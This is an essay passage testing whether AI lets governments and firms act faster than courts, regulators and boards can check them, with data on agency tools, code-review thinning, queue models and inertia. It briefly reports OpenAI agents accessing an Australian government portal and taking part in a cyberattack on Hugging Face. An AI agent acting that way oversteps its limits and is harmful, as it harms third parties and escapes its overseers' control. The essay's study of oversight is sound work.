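Almost every speed figure comes from someone who built, bought or promoted the tool. Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026) takes the table's SweetREX claim from documents that also describe how DOGE pitched the tool to government employees. The table's software claim, which Bradbury made in the same July speech, is the largest reported saving on a whole task.

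| Case | Step that AI speeds up | Reported gain | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Transportation, rules | First draft of a proposal | 20 minutes per draft | The department's general counsel, as an expectation |
| Department of Transportation, software | Producing new software | From 18 months to 18 weeks | The department's deputy secretary |
| DOGE's SweetREX | Reading public comments | More than 100,000 in under half an hour | DOGE's own documents |
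| AERO | Choosing whom to investigate | No figure found | Nobody |
| Virginia | Finding rules to cut | No figure found | Nobody |
| United Arab Emirates | Drafting and revising laws | Up to 70 percent less time | The government, as a forecast |
| Britain's Consult | Sorting consultation responses | 50,000 in about two hours | The government, testing its own tool |

None of these figures independently measures how long a government takes to complete an action that a court or legislature might want to stop. The software claim covers a whole task, but courts rarely need to review new software, and Bradbury did not explain which projects he was comparing. The British test is the most careful, but a minister may still take months to act on a consultation that officials sort in an afternoon.

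Most of the tools are less than two years old, so the lack of measurements is only weak evidence that they make no difference. The time savings on reading and sorting are believable, because AI can read 50,000 short texts faster than people can. These savings probably matter more for choosing whose grant to cancel or whom to investigate than for writing rules, since officials can act on a list of names without a public comment period. The lag argument is therefore stronger for enforcement and funding decisions than for rulemaking, where officials have made most of the promises.

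Researchers don't need the agencies' help to test whether AI is speeding up rulemaking, because the Federal Register publishes the date of every proposed and final rule. If AI is speeding up the Department of Transportation, the time between the two should shrink over the next few years, and by more than at agencies that use AI less. The department would also have to issue as many rules of similar difficulty as before, because an agency can easily look faster by choosing simpler ones. Repeals also complicate the comparison, since an agency that skips the public comment period will appear very fast with or without AI.

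## Are firms using AI moving faster than their regulators?

Financial firms have adopted AI faster than their regulators, but nobody has measured whether firms now act faster than regulators can check. The corporate version of the oversight-lag argument is that company leaders use AI to launch products, lobby, comment on proposed rules and sue at lower cost, while regulators and boards of directors work no faster than before.

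Lobbyists saw early that AI could help them. The Brennan Center's *Congress Must Keep Pace with AI* (2024) quotes an advertisement for software that would read a defence bill of more than 2,500 pages, pick out the parts that mattered to each client and email a dozen congressional staffers. Staffers were still searching such bills by keyword. AI also makes lawsuits cheaper to prepare, and courts already receive AI-generated filings.

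### Financial firms and their supervisors

The most direct comparison of AI use by firms and regulators comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). Between October 2025 and January 2026, the centre surveyed 352 financial firms and 130 central banks and other regulators. In the table, "advanced use" means an organisation had moved beyond pilots and was expanding its use of AI or reorganising around it. Agents are AI systems that pursue a goal through several steps on their own.

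| Measure | Firms | Regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced use of AI, all countries | 40% | 20% |
| Advanced use, advanced economies | 51% | 33% |
| Advanced use, emerging and developing economies | 32% | 10% |
| Generative AI, at least in a pilot | 71% | 52% |
| AI agents, at least in a pilot | 52% | 28% |

The gap is wide, but fintechs (young, technology-based financial companies) account for much of it. Only 30 percent of banks, insurers and other traditional institutions reported advanced use, so the gap for them is half the overall one. Respondents also rated themselves, and those keen on AI were probably more likely to answer. Only two of the regulators operate in North America, so the survey is a poor guide to the United States.

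Most of what the firms do with AI gives regulators little extra to check. Four of the five most common uses are in the back office, such as automating routine processes and writing software. New products are a better sign of oversight lag. Among firms with advanced use, 51 percent were piloting or selling new financial products that rely on AI, compared with 28 percent of other firms. A supervisor has to understand those products before it can judge them, and 79 percent of regulators said that being able to explain an AI system's decisions was important or critical to their work. Only half of the firms had adopted methods for explaining those decisions.

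Regulators have also begun to use AI for supervision. About 31 percent were at least piloting it to watch markets for misconduct, and 27 percent to supervise how firms guard against money laundering. They most often attributed their slow progress to a lack of training and skilled staff, closely followed by poor data and inadequate technology. More funding would help with most of these problems.

None of these percentages measures lag, because a regulator without AI can still order a bank to stop selling a product, and one with excellent AI may take a year to decide. The survey shows that firms are ahead of regulators in adopting AI, which makes a growing lag plausible. To test this, researchers would need to compare how long firms take to launch products with how long supervisors take to find and stop the harmful ones.

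### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

A campaign in California shows how easily a regulator's opponents can put pressure on it, although no one has established that the campaign used AI. It targeted the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. After nearly two years of work, the agency proposed two rules to move households from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric heat pumps. The rules set sales targets for heat pumps, rising to 90 percent of new heaters by 2036, and charged manufacturers a fee on each gas appliance. The agency estimated that cleaner air would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths.

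Before the vote, the board received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. Most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments. The emails came through CiviClick, a company in Washington, D.C., that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign but would not say who had paid him. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the Southern California Gas Company, which opposed the rules. In June 2025 the board rejected the rules by seven votes to five and sent them back to a committee.

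In February 2026, the Los Angeles Times article *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* reported that CiviClick's platform had generated the emails. The original version, still available as Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, reported that it was unclear how the campaign had used AI. After publication, CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said that AI had not written these emails, though other campaigns were using the tool. He refused to explain how the company had produced them, citing confidentiality. According to Planning Magazine, the agency analysed the emails' language and metadata and found them suspect, but did not definitively conclude that AI had written the emails.

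The evidence that some of the emails were fake is stronger. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that one of them thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his staff had written. Several messages came from the same CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. Staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders, and five replied. Two confirmed they had sent a letter, and three knew nothing about theirs.

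Five replies are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 emails were false. Even if the agency had written to every sender, it could have expected fewer than 600 replies at the same response rate. AI might not have helped. A tool like the British government's Consult could have sorted the emails into themes within about an hour, but it could not have determined whether the people named as senders had agreed to send them.

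It is also unclear how much the emails affected the vote. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. Klink, a consultant with a commercial interest in saying so, claimed in a sponsored article that CiviClick "made the ultimate difference". But the board was under other pressures too. In the weeks before the vote, a federal prosecutor appointed by Trump had threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances. Almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, and many of the roughly 250 people who took part in the board's meeting worried about the cost. The vote was close enough that the emails or any of these other pressures could have decided it.

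California's legislature responded quickly to the newspaper's report. Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced a bill that prohibits anyone from knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has contacted a government agency. Under the bill, agencies also need not treat messages from AI as if people had sent them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026). This matters for public records requests, which California agencies must answer within ten days. The Assembly passed the final bill 74–0 and the Senate 37–0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026), and GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) lists it as law from 30 September 2026.

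The statute came seven months after the newspaper story, which is fast for a legislature, but the board had rejected the rules almost sixteen months earlier. The new law might not have covered the South Coast campaign, because it concerns fakes made with AI and Clevinger denies using AI. Agencies will also have to distinguish AI posing as people from real people who used AI to help them write. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, such help may be especially valuable to people with disabilities.

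The South Coast agency is considering a secure portal and a system to verify that each comment comes from a human. Either would make senders do some of the checking that staff could not do after comments arrived, but might also discourage genuine commenters who have little time.

Companies ran fake grassroots campaigns long before generative AI, so AI would mainly make them cheaper and harder to spot. In 2023, two Brookings scholars quoted by the Brennan Center predicted an "arms race" in which commenters and agencies each use more AI without producing better rules. California now outlaws part of the practice of fake grassroots campaigning, but the best-known case may have been an ordinary email campaign with some forged names.

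### Seven weeks, twelve weeks and a year

Frontier AI developers replace their products much faster than anyone inspects them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the leading model changed about every seven weeks. Illinois will require yearly audits of AI developers from 2028, so at that pace the lead would change about seven times between audits.

This comparison overstates how slow the audits are. Epoch AI's figure covers the whole industry, and a single company takes the lead less often. An auditor can also examine how a company tests its models and responds to incidents, and those procedures may outlast several models. A yearly audit will still miss a company that drops a safety test and restores it before the auditor arrives, unless the company has to keep records.

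The European Commission can enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models without waiting for an annual date. It gained this power in August 2026, a year after the rules began to apply. How late it acts in each case will depend on how soon it learns of a problem and how long it takes to investigate.

Even an affected government may take months to learn of a problem. An OpenAI agent accessed an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026, and OpenAI notified the government on 10 September, 84 days later. OpenAI may have needed part of that time to discover the access itself, but the delay still shows how much an overseer's speed can depend on the company it oversees. Faster investigators in Australia could not have acted on a notice they had not received. A legal deadline for reporting incidents might have helped more, but only once OpenAI knew about the access.

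One case doesn't show what is normal among AI developers, and when a company never reports an incident, there is no interval to measure.

### What company boards know

A company's board of directors should be able to find out what the company is doing sooner than a regulator can. The board appoints and can dismiss the company's leaders, and it can demand documents without a court's permission. But most boards meet only a few times a year and learn about the business largely from the executives they oversee.

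Directors have a legal duty to keep themselves informed and to maintain systems that report serious risks to them, as Blycha, Myint and colleagues explain in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). In 2019, for example, Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of an ice-cream maker for having no system to monitor food safety. Blycha and colleagues think that employees in most organisations now use AI agents without approval, often without directors knowing. They offer no survey to support this, and they are arguing for a new technical system to control such agents. If they are right, many boards lag behind their own firms' use of AI because nobody has told them about it. Those directors could still be liable, because they are also judged on what they ought to have known.

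A board that acts quickly can still fail. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but most of the staff threatened to leave and he was back within five days. The directors had the formal authority to dismiss him and used it without delay, but they didn't have enough support inside the company to make the decision last.

### Markets, insurers and lawsuits

The main reply to the corporate version of the argument is that firms face checks that don't depend on regulators. Customers can leave, insurers can raise their prices, and injured people can sue under laws that long predate AI. Two rulings in 2024 relied on such laws. A Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A federal court in California allowed a case against Workday, which sells AI software for screening job applicants, to proceed on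 the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent.

Public officials can use the courts in the same way. In July 2026, OpenAI agents took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general announced an investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. The lawsuit came quickly, four months after the incident, but no court has yet ruled on the allegations, and a final judgment could take years.

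Penalties against firms can be very large even when they come late. Jefferson Public Radio's *California lawmakers conclude the legislative session. Here's what they passed* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Meta announced a $17.1 billion settlement with several states over child safety. That case concerned social media, and the settlement came many years after children had begun to use Meta's platforms. It could compensate the states and frighten other companies, but it could not change the childhoods of people who had already grown up using the platforms. Liability is therefore a better answer to the lag argument where money can repair the harm, or where company leaders expect to be caught and change course beforehand.

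Insurers could act earlier, since they set prices before anything goes wrong, but they need to know who would be liable. Blycha and colleagues argue that this is often unclear when AI agents from several companies act together, and they expect courts to struggle to trace the evidence back to a responsible person.

Firms may also gain less speed from AI than the argument assumes. In the Cambridge survey, 43 percent of firms reported that AI had not changed their profits, while 40 percent reported an increase. Only 14 percent considered AI transformational to their strategy. Many firms that have adopted AI may therefore be doing much the same things at much the same pace as before. But profits are an imperfect guide, because some of the activities that burden regulators don't produce revenue that firms would attribute to AI. A gas company that used AI-generated emails to defeat a rule, for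 example, would see the benefit in its ordinary gas sales.

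## Is checking an action harder than taking it?

Checking is easier than acting when the checker has a text and a clear standard to judge it by. It is harder when the important facts are in someone else's files, or when the legality of an act depends on why an official did it. The lag argument's second premise, that AI speeds up checking less than action, is therefore probably true of some government decisions and false of others.

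### One flaw is enough

Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to 8,633 takes some trial and error, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 89 times 97 is the answer. Similarly, a lawyer has to search for a precedent that supports an argument, but a clerk checking the citation only has to look it up, which is how courts catch citations that AI has invented. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) calls this "easy verification" and contrasts it with "shaky verification", examples of which include thalidomide, a drug that chemists could make before biologists could test its long-term side effects.

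An overseer also needs to find only one fatal flaw. An agency defending a regulation has to be right about its legal authority, procedure, evidence and answers to important comments. An opponent can win by showing a serious mistake in any of them.

This advantage disappears when the action is lawful. A checker can stop at the first fatal flaw but has to review everything before concluding that there is none, so if most actions are lawful, most checks will be long.

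### What the checker cannot see

Agencies usually know more about their subject than the legislatures that created them and the courts that review them, as Caputo explains in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025). Caputo reports that when the Supreme Court was considering a technical dispute about emissions in the 1980s, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

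Legality can also depend on purpose and context. Dismissing an employee may be lawful if she did her job badly and unlawful if her manager wanted to punish her for reporting a crime. The dismissal letter could be identical in both cases, so an AI system that read every such letter in the government could not tell the two cases apart without other evidence.

Omissions are even harder to check because they leave no text. A benefits office that never answers an application produces no decision for a judge to read. A regulation that ignores an important study may read as well as one that discusses it, and only someone who knows about the study will notice the omission.

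Finally, overseers spend time making sure they are right, even when they already suspect the answer, because their errors are public. A judge who wrongly blocks a programme can expect an appeal, and a newspaper that wrongly accuses an official may have to print a correction or pay damages.

Catalini and colleagues put some of these difficulties into a formula:

*cost of checking = expert's wage × time until the truth comes out ÷ expert's experience*

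Experienced people check faster, but they are paid more. An expert who checks twice as fast but earns three times the wage costs 50 percent more per check. Meanwhile, the cost of having AI do the task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. Catalini and colleagues conclude that AI will be able to do more and more work that nobody can afford to check. They also expect a shortage of experts, because junior staff learn by doing the routine work that AI takes over.

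This conclusion is theoretical and follows largely from the assumption that computing power grows much faster than human expertise. The formula also suits some overseers better than others. An auditor may have to wait years to learn whether a programme worked, but a court can rule an action outside an agency's authority on the day the agency takes it.

The part of the model about who pays for checking applies better to government. An action goes unchecked if checking it costs more than the available budget. Catalini and colleagues expect companies that are liable for mistakes to raise that budget. In the United States, Congress sets the budgets of the courts and the GAO, and an agency that doubles its actions doesn't have to pay for twice as much oversight.

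### A queue of reviews

A simple model from queueing theory shows what happens when actions increase and the capacity to review them does not. If an overseer can review more actions a month than arrive, the average time from an action's arrival to the end of its review is:

*time in months = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)*

| Actions a month | Capacity a month | Average time to clear one |
|---|---|---|
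| 80 | 100 | 1.5 days |
| 95 | 100 | 6 days |
| 120 | 100 | No limit: the backlog grows by 20 a month |
| 120 | 130 | 3 days |

The formula assumes that actions arrive at random, that a single reviewer takes them in order, and that one review takes longer than another only by chance. If every review took exactly the same time, the first two waits would fall to about 0.9 and 3.2 days, but the backlog in the third row would grow just as fast.

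The wait depends on spare capacity, so it can rise much faster than the workload. A 19 percent increase, from 80 to 95 actions, makes the wait four times as long. Another 10 percent would push the workload past 100, and the backlog would grow without limit. This gives some support to Rozenshtein's claim that an executive even 10 percent more powerful would matter a great deal, provided the extra power takes the form of more actions and the overseers are already busy.

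The model is also encouraging for overseers, because they don't need to match the executive's AI. If a reviewer becomes 30 percent faster, a backlog that would have grown indefinitely becomes a three-day wait. But the improvement has to come early. If 120 actions arrive each month and the reviewer can check only 100, 120 cases would be waiting after six months. A reviewer who could then handle 130 a month would need a year to clear them.

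Courts differ from the model in several ways. They often take urgent cases first, and many actions never reach them because nobody sues. Overseers under pressure can also look less closely at each case, which keeps the queue short but makes the reviews worse.

### A company that doubled its output

One software company did much the same when its developers began to write code with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company, whose chief technology officer had set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output per engineer within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they go into the product.

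| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that people reviewed about 2.4 times as many changes as before, while the number nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, and handled the extra load mostly by approving changes without comment.

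The thinner reviews did no obvious damage. The share of changes the company had to reverse did not rise, and developers' code did not seem to need more fixes after they used AI. The earlier reviews may have been more thorough than necessary, or the AI reviewers may have been effective. He and colleagues take the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that such measures can miss defects and don't account for code becoming harder to maintain.

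How much of the increase AI caused is less certain, because developers chose when to start using it. The researchers' preferred estimate is that AI raised a developer's output about 1.5 times rather than twofold. They also expect most companies to gain less, since this one did not limit spending on AI tools.

Studies of open-source software point mostly the same way. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 code repositories from AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80 percent of the changes that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when each contributor, rather than each change, counts equally, so a few very productive people probably account for most of it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes made by a person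 together with AI closed without any explicit review. It also found that outsiders who used AI got their changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than a project's core members.

When people do review AI-written code, they may take longer. At He's company, AI-written changes took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to approval, after adjusting for their size. They did not need more rounds of review, but a larger study cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found 11.8 percent more rounds for AI-written code.

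### From software to law

The software evidence supports one part of the lag argument well. When output grows faster than the number of reviewers, an organisation may let reviews become less thorough before it slows its output. The evidence doesn't show that governments will double their output.

Code review also differs from legal oversight in ways that make the comparison too optimistic. Programmers can test code before they release it, and users often notice quickly when it fails. A person who wrongly loses a disability pension may take months to find a lawyer, so a low rate of reversals would be much weaker evidence of good decisions at an agency than of good code. Code reviewers work for the same company as the author and can ask what a change is for, while an agency may fight a court or a committee to keep its records private.

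Code review and court review differ most in what happens while the review is pending. A code change normally waits for approval, so a slow reviewer delays its author, whereas a government action usually takes effect at once, so a slow court delays the person challenging it. The software company's backlog held up its own work, which gave it a reason to fix the problem. An agency may benefit from a backlog, as Immigration and Customs Enforcement did when detainees waited in jail for a ruling.

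The comparison is too pessimistic in one respect, because a judge who approves an action in a contested case normally has to give reasons, and the losing side can appeal. These protections are much weaker when nobody contests the case.

### People who check with AI's help

Courts grant a default judgment when a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit. The main trial court in Los Angeles handles up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases, and its attorneys spend an average of four minutes on each. In that time they have to check more than a dozen legal requirements against a file of about 55 pages. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 188 judgments that the court had granted and found that it should have refused 4 percent outright, for example because the debt was too old. In 10 percent, a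 requirement for the amount owed had not been met. At the 4 percent rate, more than a thousand people a year in Los Angeles would lose cases they should not have lost.

The researchers then built an AI tool that recommends an answer on each requirement and cites the relevant passage in the file. They tested it on 66 law students. Students with the tool were 6.0 percent more accurate and 25.9 percent faster on the average requirement than students without it.

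A reviewer who needs 25.9 percent less time can handle about 35 percent more cases. In the queue model, this would raise capacity from 100 to about 135 a month, enough to handle an increase from 80 actions to 120 but not a doubling to 160. It also wouldn't make up for the court's existing shortage of time. The research assistants who re-examined the judgments needed 14 minutes per case, three and a half times as long as the court's attorneys spend. Meanwhile, debt buyers may use AI to file more lawsuits.

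AI helped these students on a task that was already fairly easy to check, since they could open the file and see whether the date or the amount was there. People do less well when they have no such evidence. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people difficult questions on which an AI model had little confidence, along with the model's two most likely answers and short explanations. Their accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, about the same as the model alone. Most of the gain came from adopting the model's correct suggestions. Where the model was wrong, people improved by only about 5 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

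The participants were members of the public recruited online, and the model was a small one from 2025, so judges with better tools might do better. But other studies have found similar problems. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checking AI agents' work became more confident when they could see the agents' steps more clearly, but not meaningfully more accurate. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a review of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

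An overseer could still gain a lot from a tool that helps only with easy checks. If AI finds the missing dates and miscalculated sums, judges and auditors have more time for questions of motive and context. Worledge and colleagues hope for a similar benefit, and report that several Los Angeles judges are considering a stricter reading of one evidence rule even though it would mean more manual review. But Congress or a court administrator might see how quickly the easy checks now go and cut the staff who do the hard ones.

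Using AI to check AI avoids the shortage of people, and He's company mostly did this. Catalini and colleagues warn that it can create false confidence, because a checker that resembles the system it is checking may make the same mistakes. An overseer could reduce this risk by using a different model from the agency's, though models from different companies may still make some of the same mistakes.

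### Checking only a sample

Overseers don't have to check everything. Tax authorities audit a small share of returns and rely on the fear of an audit to keep most of the others honest. Someone who cares only about the average result will obey the rules if:

*chance of detection × penalty > gain from breaking them*

Suppose a contractor can gain $1,000 by sending the government a false bill, and auditors check 100 of the 1,000 bills that arrive each month. The chance of detection is 10 percent, so the penalty must be more than $10,000 to deter fraud. If AI helps contractors send 10,000 bills and the auditors still check 100, the chance falls to 1 percent and the penalty must rise tenfold, to more than $100,000. This assumes that auditors choose bills at random and always recognise a false one. If they miss half of the false bills they check, the penalty must be twice as large.

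Legislatures can raise fines for contractors, although a contractor who can't pay $100,000 won't fear that fine much more than one of $50,000. Agencies are harder to deter. When an agency breaks the law, a court will often cancel the action, which takes away the gain but adds no penalty. If courts cancel one in a hundred of an agency's unlawful actions, the agency keeps the gains from the other ninety-nine and has little reason to stop.

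Courts could deter agencies better if a ruling on one action also cancelled all the others like it. This would make particular sense when one AI system made all the decisions, since it may repeat the same error thousands of times. But *Trump v. CASA* made such broad rulings harder to obtain by limiting nationwide injunctions.

Sampling works much better for finding out how often a system goes wrong. A random sample of 400 decisions measures an error rate to within about five percentage points, whether the agency made ten thousand decisions or a million. An audit office could therefore monitor a fast-growing AI system without growing at the same rate. Caputo argues that an overseer can also often reuse one evaluation of a system across many decisions, so the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the number of actions. A person whose case was wrongly decided but not sampled would still have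 to challenge the decision separately.

### AI drafting that nobody can detect

Some checks depend on knowing that AI was involved. Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, argues that people cannot challenge AI drafting if they can't detect it (abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog, *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026). Agencies don't say which regulations they wrote with AI, and AI's text can pass for a person's. Someone who believes that officials improperly left a decision to AI therefore doesn't know which regulation to challenge. The presumption of regularity adds to the difficulty, because under it courts assume that officials did their work properly unless there is evidence that they did not.

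Asking the agency may not help. In July 2025, the legal group Student Defense asked the Education Department for records on whether and how it was using AI to analyse public comments. The department did not respond, and the group sued.

Agencies had hidden help writing regulations before AI. In *Regulatory Body Shops*, Dooling and Potter describe the contractors who provide it, and warn that relying on them can weaken an agency's reasoning and leave it less able to do the work itself. Dooling thinks AI makes this problem much worse because the public can no longer assume that the agency controlled the writing.

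A post on Notice & Comment, a blog about administrative law, suggests that detection may matter less than she thinks. Courts check whether the finished regulation rests on evidence, answers the significant comments and gives coherent reasons. If it ignores important evidence, a court will strike it down no matter who or what wrote it. On this view, opponents can challenge a bad regulation without learning how the agency drafted it.

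This reply works for regulations with visible flaws, but less well for a regulation that reads well and that no official thought through. Judges often can't assess the science, so they check whether the agency considered the evidence and gave its real reasons. A long written explanation used to be fairly good evidence of this, since officials had to work through the problem to write it, but AI can produce one without anyone doing that thinking. Dooling makes the connection between writing and thinking in *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand*, where she notes that judges sometimes discover while writing an opinion that their first view of a case was wrong.

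Requiring a person to approve the draft may not restore it. According to Dooling, the Department of Government Efficiency's plan to cut regulations allowed 30 minutes of lawyers' time for each proposed and final rule. At that rate, lawyers would have nine seconds a page for an explanation as long as the 200-page one for the fine-particle limit. She also argues that people who edit a draft tend to accept its framing of the question. She is most concerned about regulations, because regulators have a stronger legal duty to explain themselves in writing than legislators whose staff draft bills with AI.

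Another post on Notice & Comment argues that the public may already have a right to learn how an agency used AI in a particular regulation. If courts agreed, opponents would know where to look, and telling them would take agencies very little effort. Judges would still have to decide how much of the work an agency may leave to AI.

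## Will slow institutions delay the executive too?

The main reply to the oversight-lag argument is that the executive is itself a slow institution. If agencies need decades to reorganise around AI, they will speed up gradually, and courts and legislatures will have time to adapt. This would defeat the argument's third premise, that inertia doesn't cancel out the speed AI gives the executive.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect AI in general to spread over decades, as electricity did. Electricity hardly showed up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factories gained little from it until their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan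 and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. One of their examples is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, which did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if AI improves quickly, so better models would not refute them. In a later guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they point out that American air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century. The agency that runs it is part of the same Department of Transportation that hopes to draft regulations in 20 minutes. They also admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and think this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

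### Why agencies adopt AI slowly

Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) lists obstacles to using AI in the American government. Agencies have too few technical staff, complicated procurement, old computer systems and burdensome legal requirements, and officials get little reward for trying anything new. Most of these problems are older than AI, so Forethought expects them to last and the government to fall further behind private companies.

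Brookings gives figures for some of the things that slow federal agencies' use of AI. Agencies start planning their budgets a year and a half before the fiscal year begins, so they have to guess what AI will be able to do by then. Getting approval to survey the public about a new tool can take six to nine months. Between the start of 2025 and April 2026, the government advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. In a survey of federal agencies published by Google Cloud, 75 percent of respondents named budgets as a constraint, 41 percent old systems and 37 percent a lack of skills. Google sells discounted AI to agencies as a remedy for tight budgets, so it has an interest in the budget finding.

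German agencies seem to have similar problems. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six officials from federal, state and local government. In their agencies, separate units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility could veto a digital project, and getting their approval often took several rounds of changes. Some officials made their projects less ambitious before asking for approval. Six people, all recruited through a course on AI, can't represent the whole German government. But the officials who had worked in teams that included compliance experts from the start reported smoother projects, so a determined government could probably remove some of the delay by reorganising.

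The German interviews also reveal a weakness in the inertia argument. Officials said that compliance units mostly stopped checking a project once they had approved it. Approval therefore delays a system's introduction, but not each later use of it. An agency might need three years to adopt a tool and then use it thousands of times a day. Inertia gives overseers time to prepare, but it doesn't help them keep up once the tool is in use.

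### The stages of a regulation

An agency that uses AI still has to follow the legal steps for making a regulation. The times below are rough because a technical correction can take months and a disputed safety standard a decade.

| Stage | Usual time | What AI could speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of evidence, costs and legal authority | Months to years | Searching studies, running calculations |
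| Drafting the proposal | Weeks to months | Most of the writing |
| White House review of important rules, before the proposal and again before the final rule | Up to 90 days each time, plus extensions | Reading the draft, but not bargaining between agencies |
| Public comment | 30 to 60 days | Nothing, since the public needs time to respond |
| Replying to comments and revising the rule | Months to more than a year | Sorting comments, drafting answers |
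| Litigation, if opponents sue | Often a year or more | Writing legal arguments, but not waiting for judges |

The fine-particle standard took nearly three years to go through all the stages before litigation. The Environmental Protection Agency announced in June 2021 that it would reconsider the limit. It published a proposal in January 2023, accepted comments for two months, and in February 2024 issued a final rule that lowered the annual limit from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre.

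AI could have sorted the 700,000 comments in about 28 hours at the speed the British government reported for its tool Consult. But the agency had spent 19 months on the rule before the first comment arrived, and officials would still have had to decide which objections were right.

### Why faster drafting saves so little

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the effect of speeding up one part of a process:

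*total speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)*

Here *f* is the share of the total time that AI speeds up, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a rule takes 36 months and drafting accounts for 9 of them, so *f* is 0.25. If AI makes drafting nine times faster, the whole process becomes only 1.29 times faster, and the rule takes 28 months. It would take 4 months only if every stage became nine times faster. Even if drafting took no time, the other stages would take 27 months.

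Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in other fields. They write that the tasks AI speeds up are rarely the bottlenecks, because earlier technologies have already made those tasks quick, while regulation and other outside constraints keep the other tasks slow.

The result depends heavily on how many stages AI affects. In the invented example below, the last column assumes that AI also halves the time for analysis and for replying to comments.

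| Stage | Months without AI | AI drafts only | AI also helps with analysis and replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Drafting | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| White House review | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Public comment | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Replies and revision | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| **Total** | **36** | **28** | **18** |

An agency that finished its rules in half the time would be a serious problem for overseers. The inertia argument is therefore convincing for tools that only write drafts, but much less so for tools that also do reliable analysis.

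Amdahl's calculation of how long one rule takes also leaves out how many rules arrive, which overseers have to worry about. Staff who spend less time drafting can start more rules at once. If drafting takes half their working hours and becomes nine times faster, they can handle 1.8 times as many rules, even though each one still takes 28 months. The White House reviewers might then become the bottleneck, but they work for the president, who can hire more of them or tell them to review less.

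### The risk of losing in court

Former federal officials warned in August 2026 that courts may overturn rules that agencies make with AI, Lee reported. The Administrative Procedure Act, the main law on rulemaking, requires reasoned decision-making from agencies. Hans van Oostrom, who directs an AI centre at the University of Florida, says people generally can't understand how most current AI systems reach their conclusions.

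A rule can survive in court even if the agency can't explain how the AI system it used works, because judges review the agency's reasons and don't require an account of how a civil servant's brain works. A court is more likely to strike down the rule if officials accept an AI system's conclusion that they can't defend themselves, or publish reasons that none of them relied on.

In 2019 the Supreme Court refused to accept the Trump administration's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census, because the evidence showed that officials had contrived it. Challengers could raise the same objection to an explanation written by AI, but in the census case they had emails and testimony from officials to support it.

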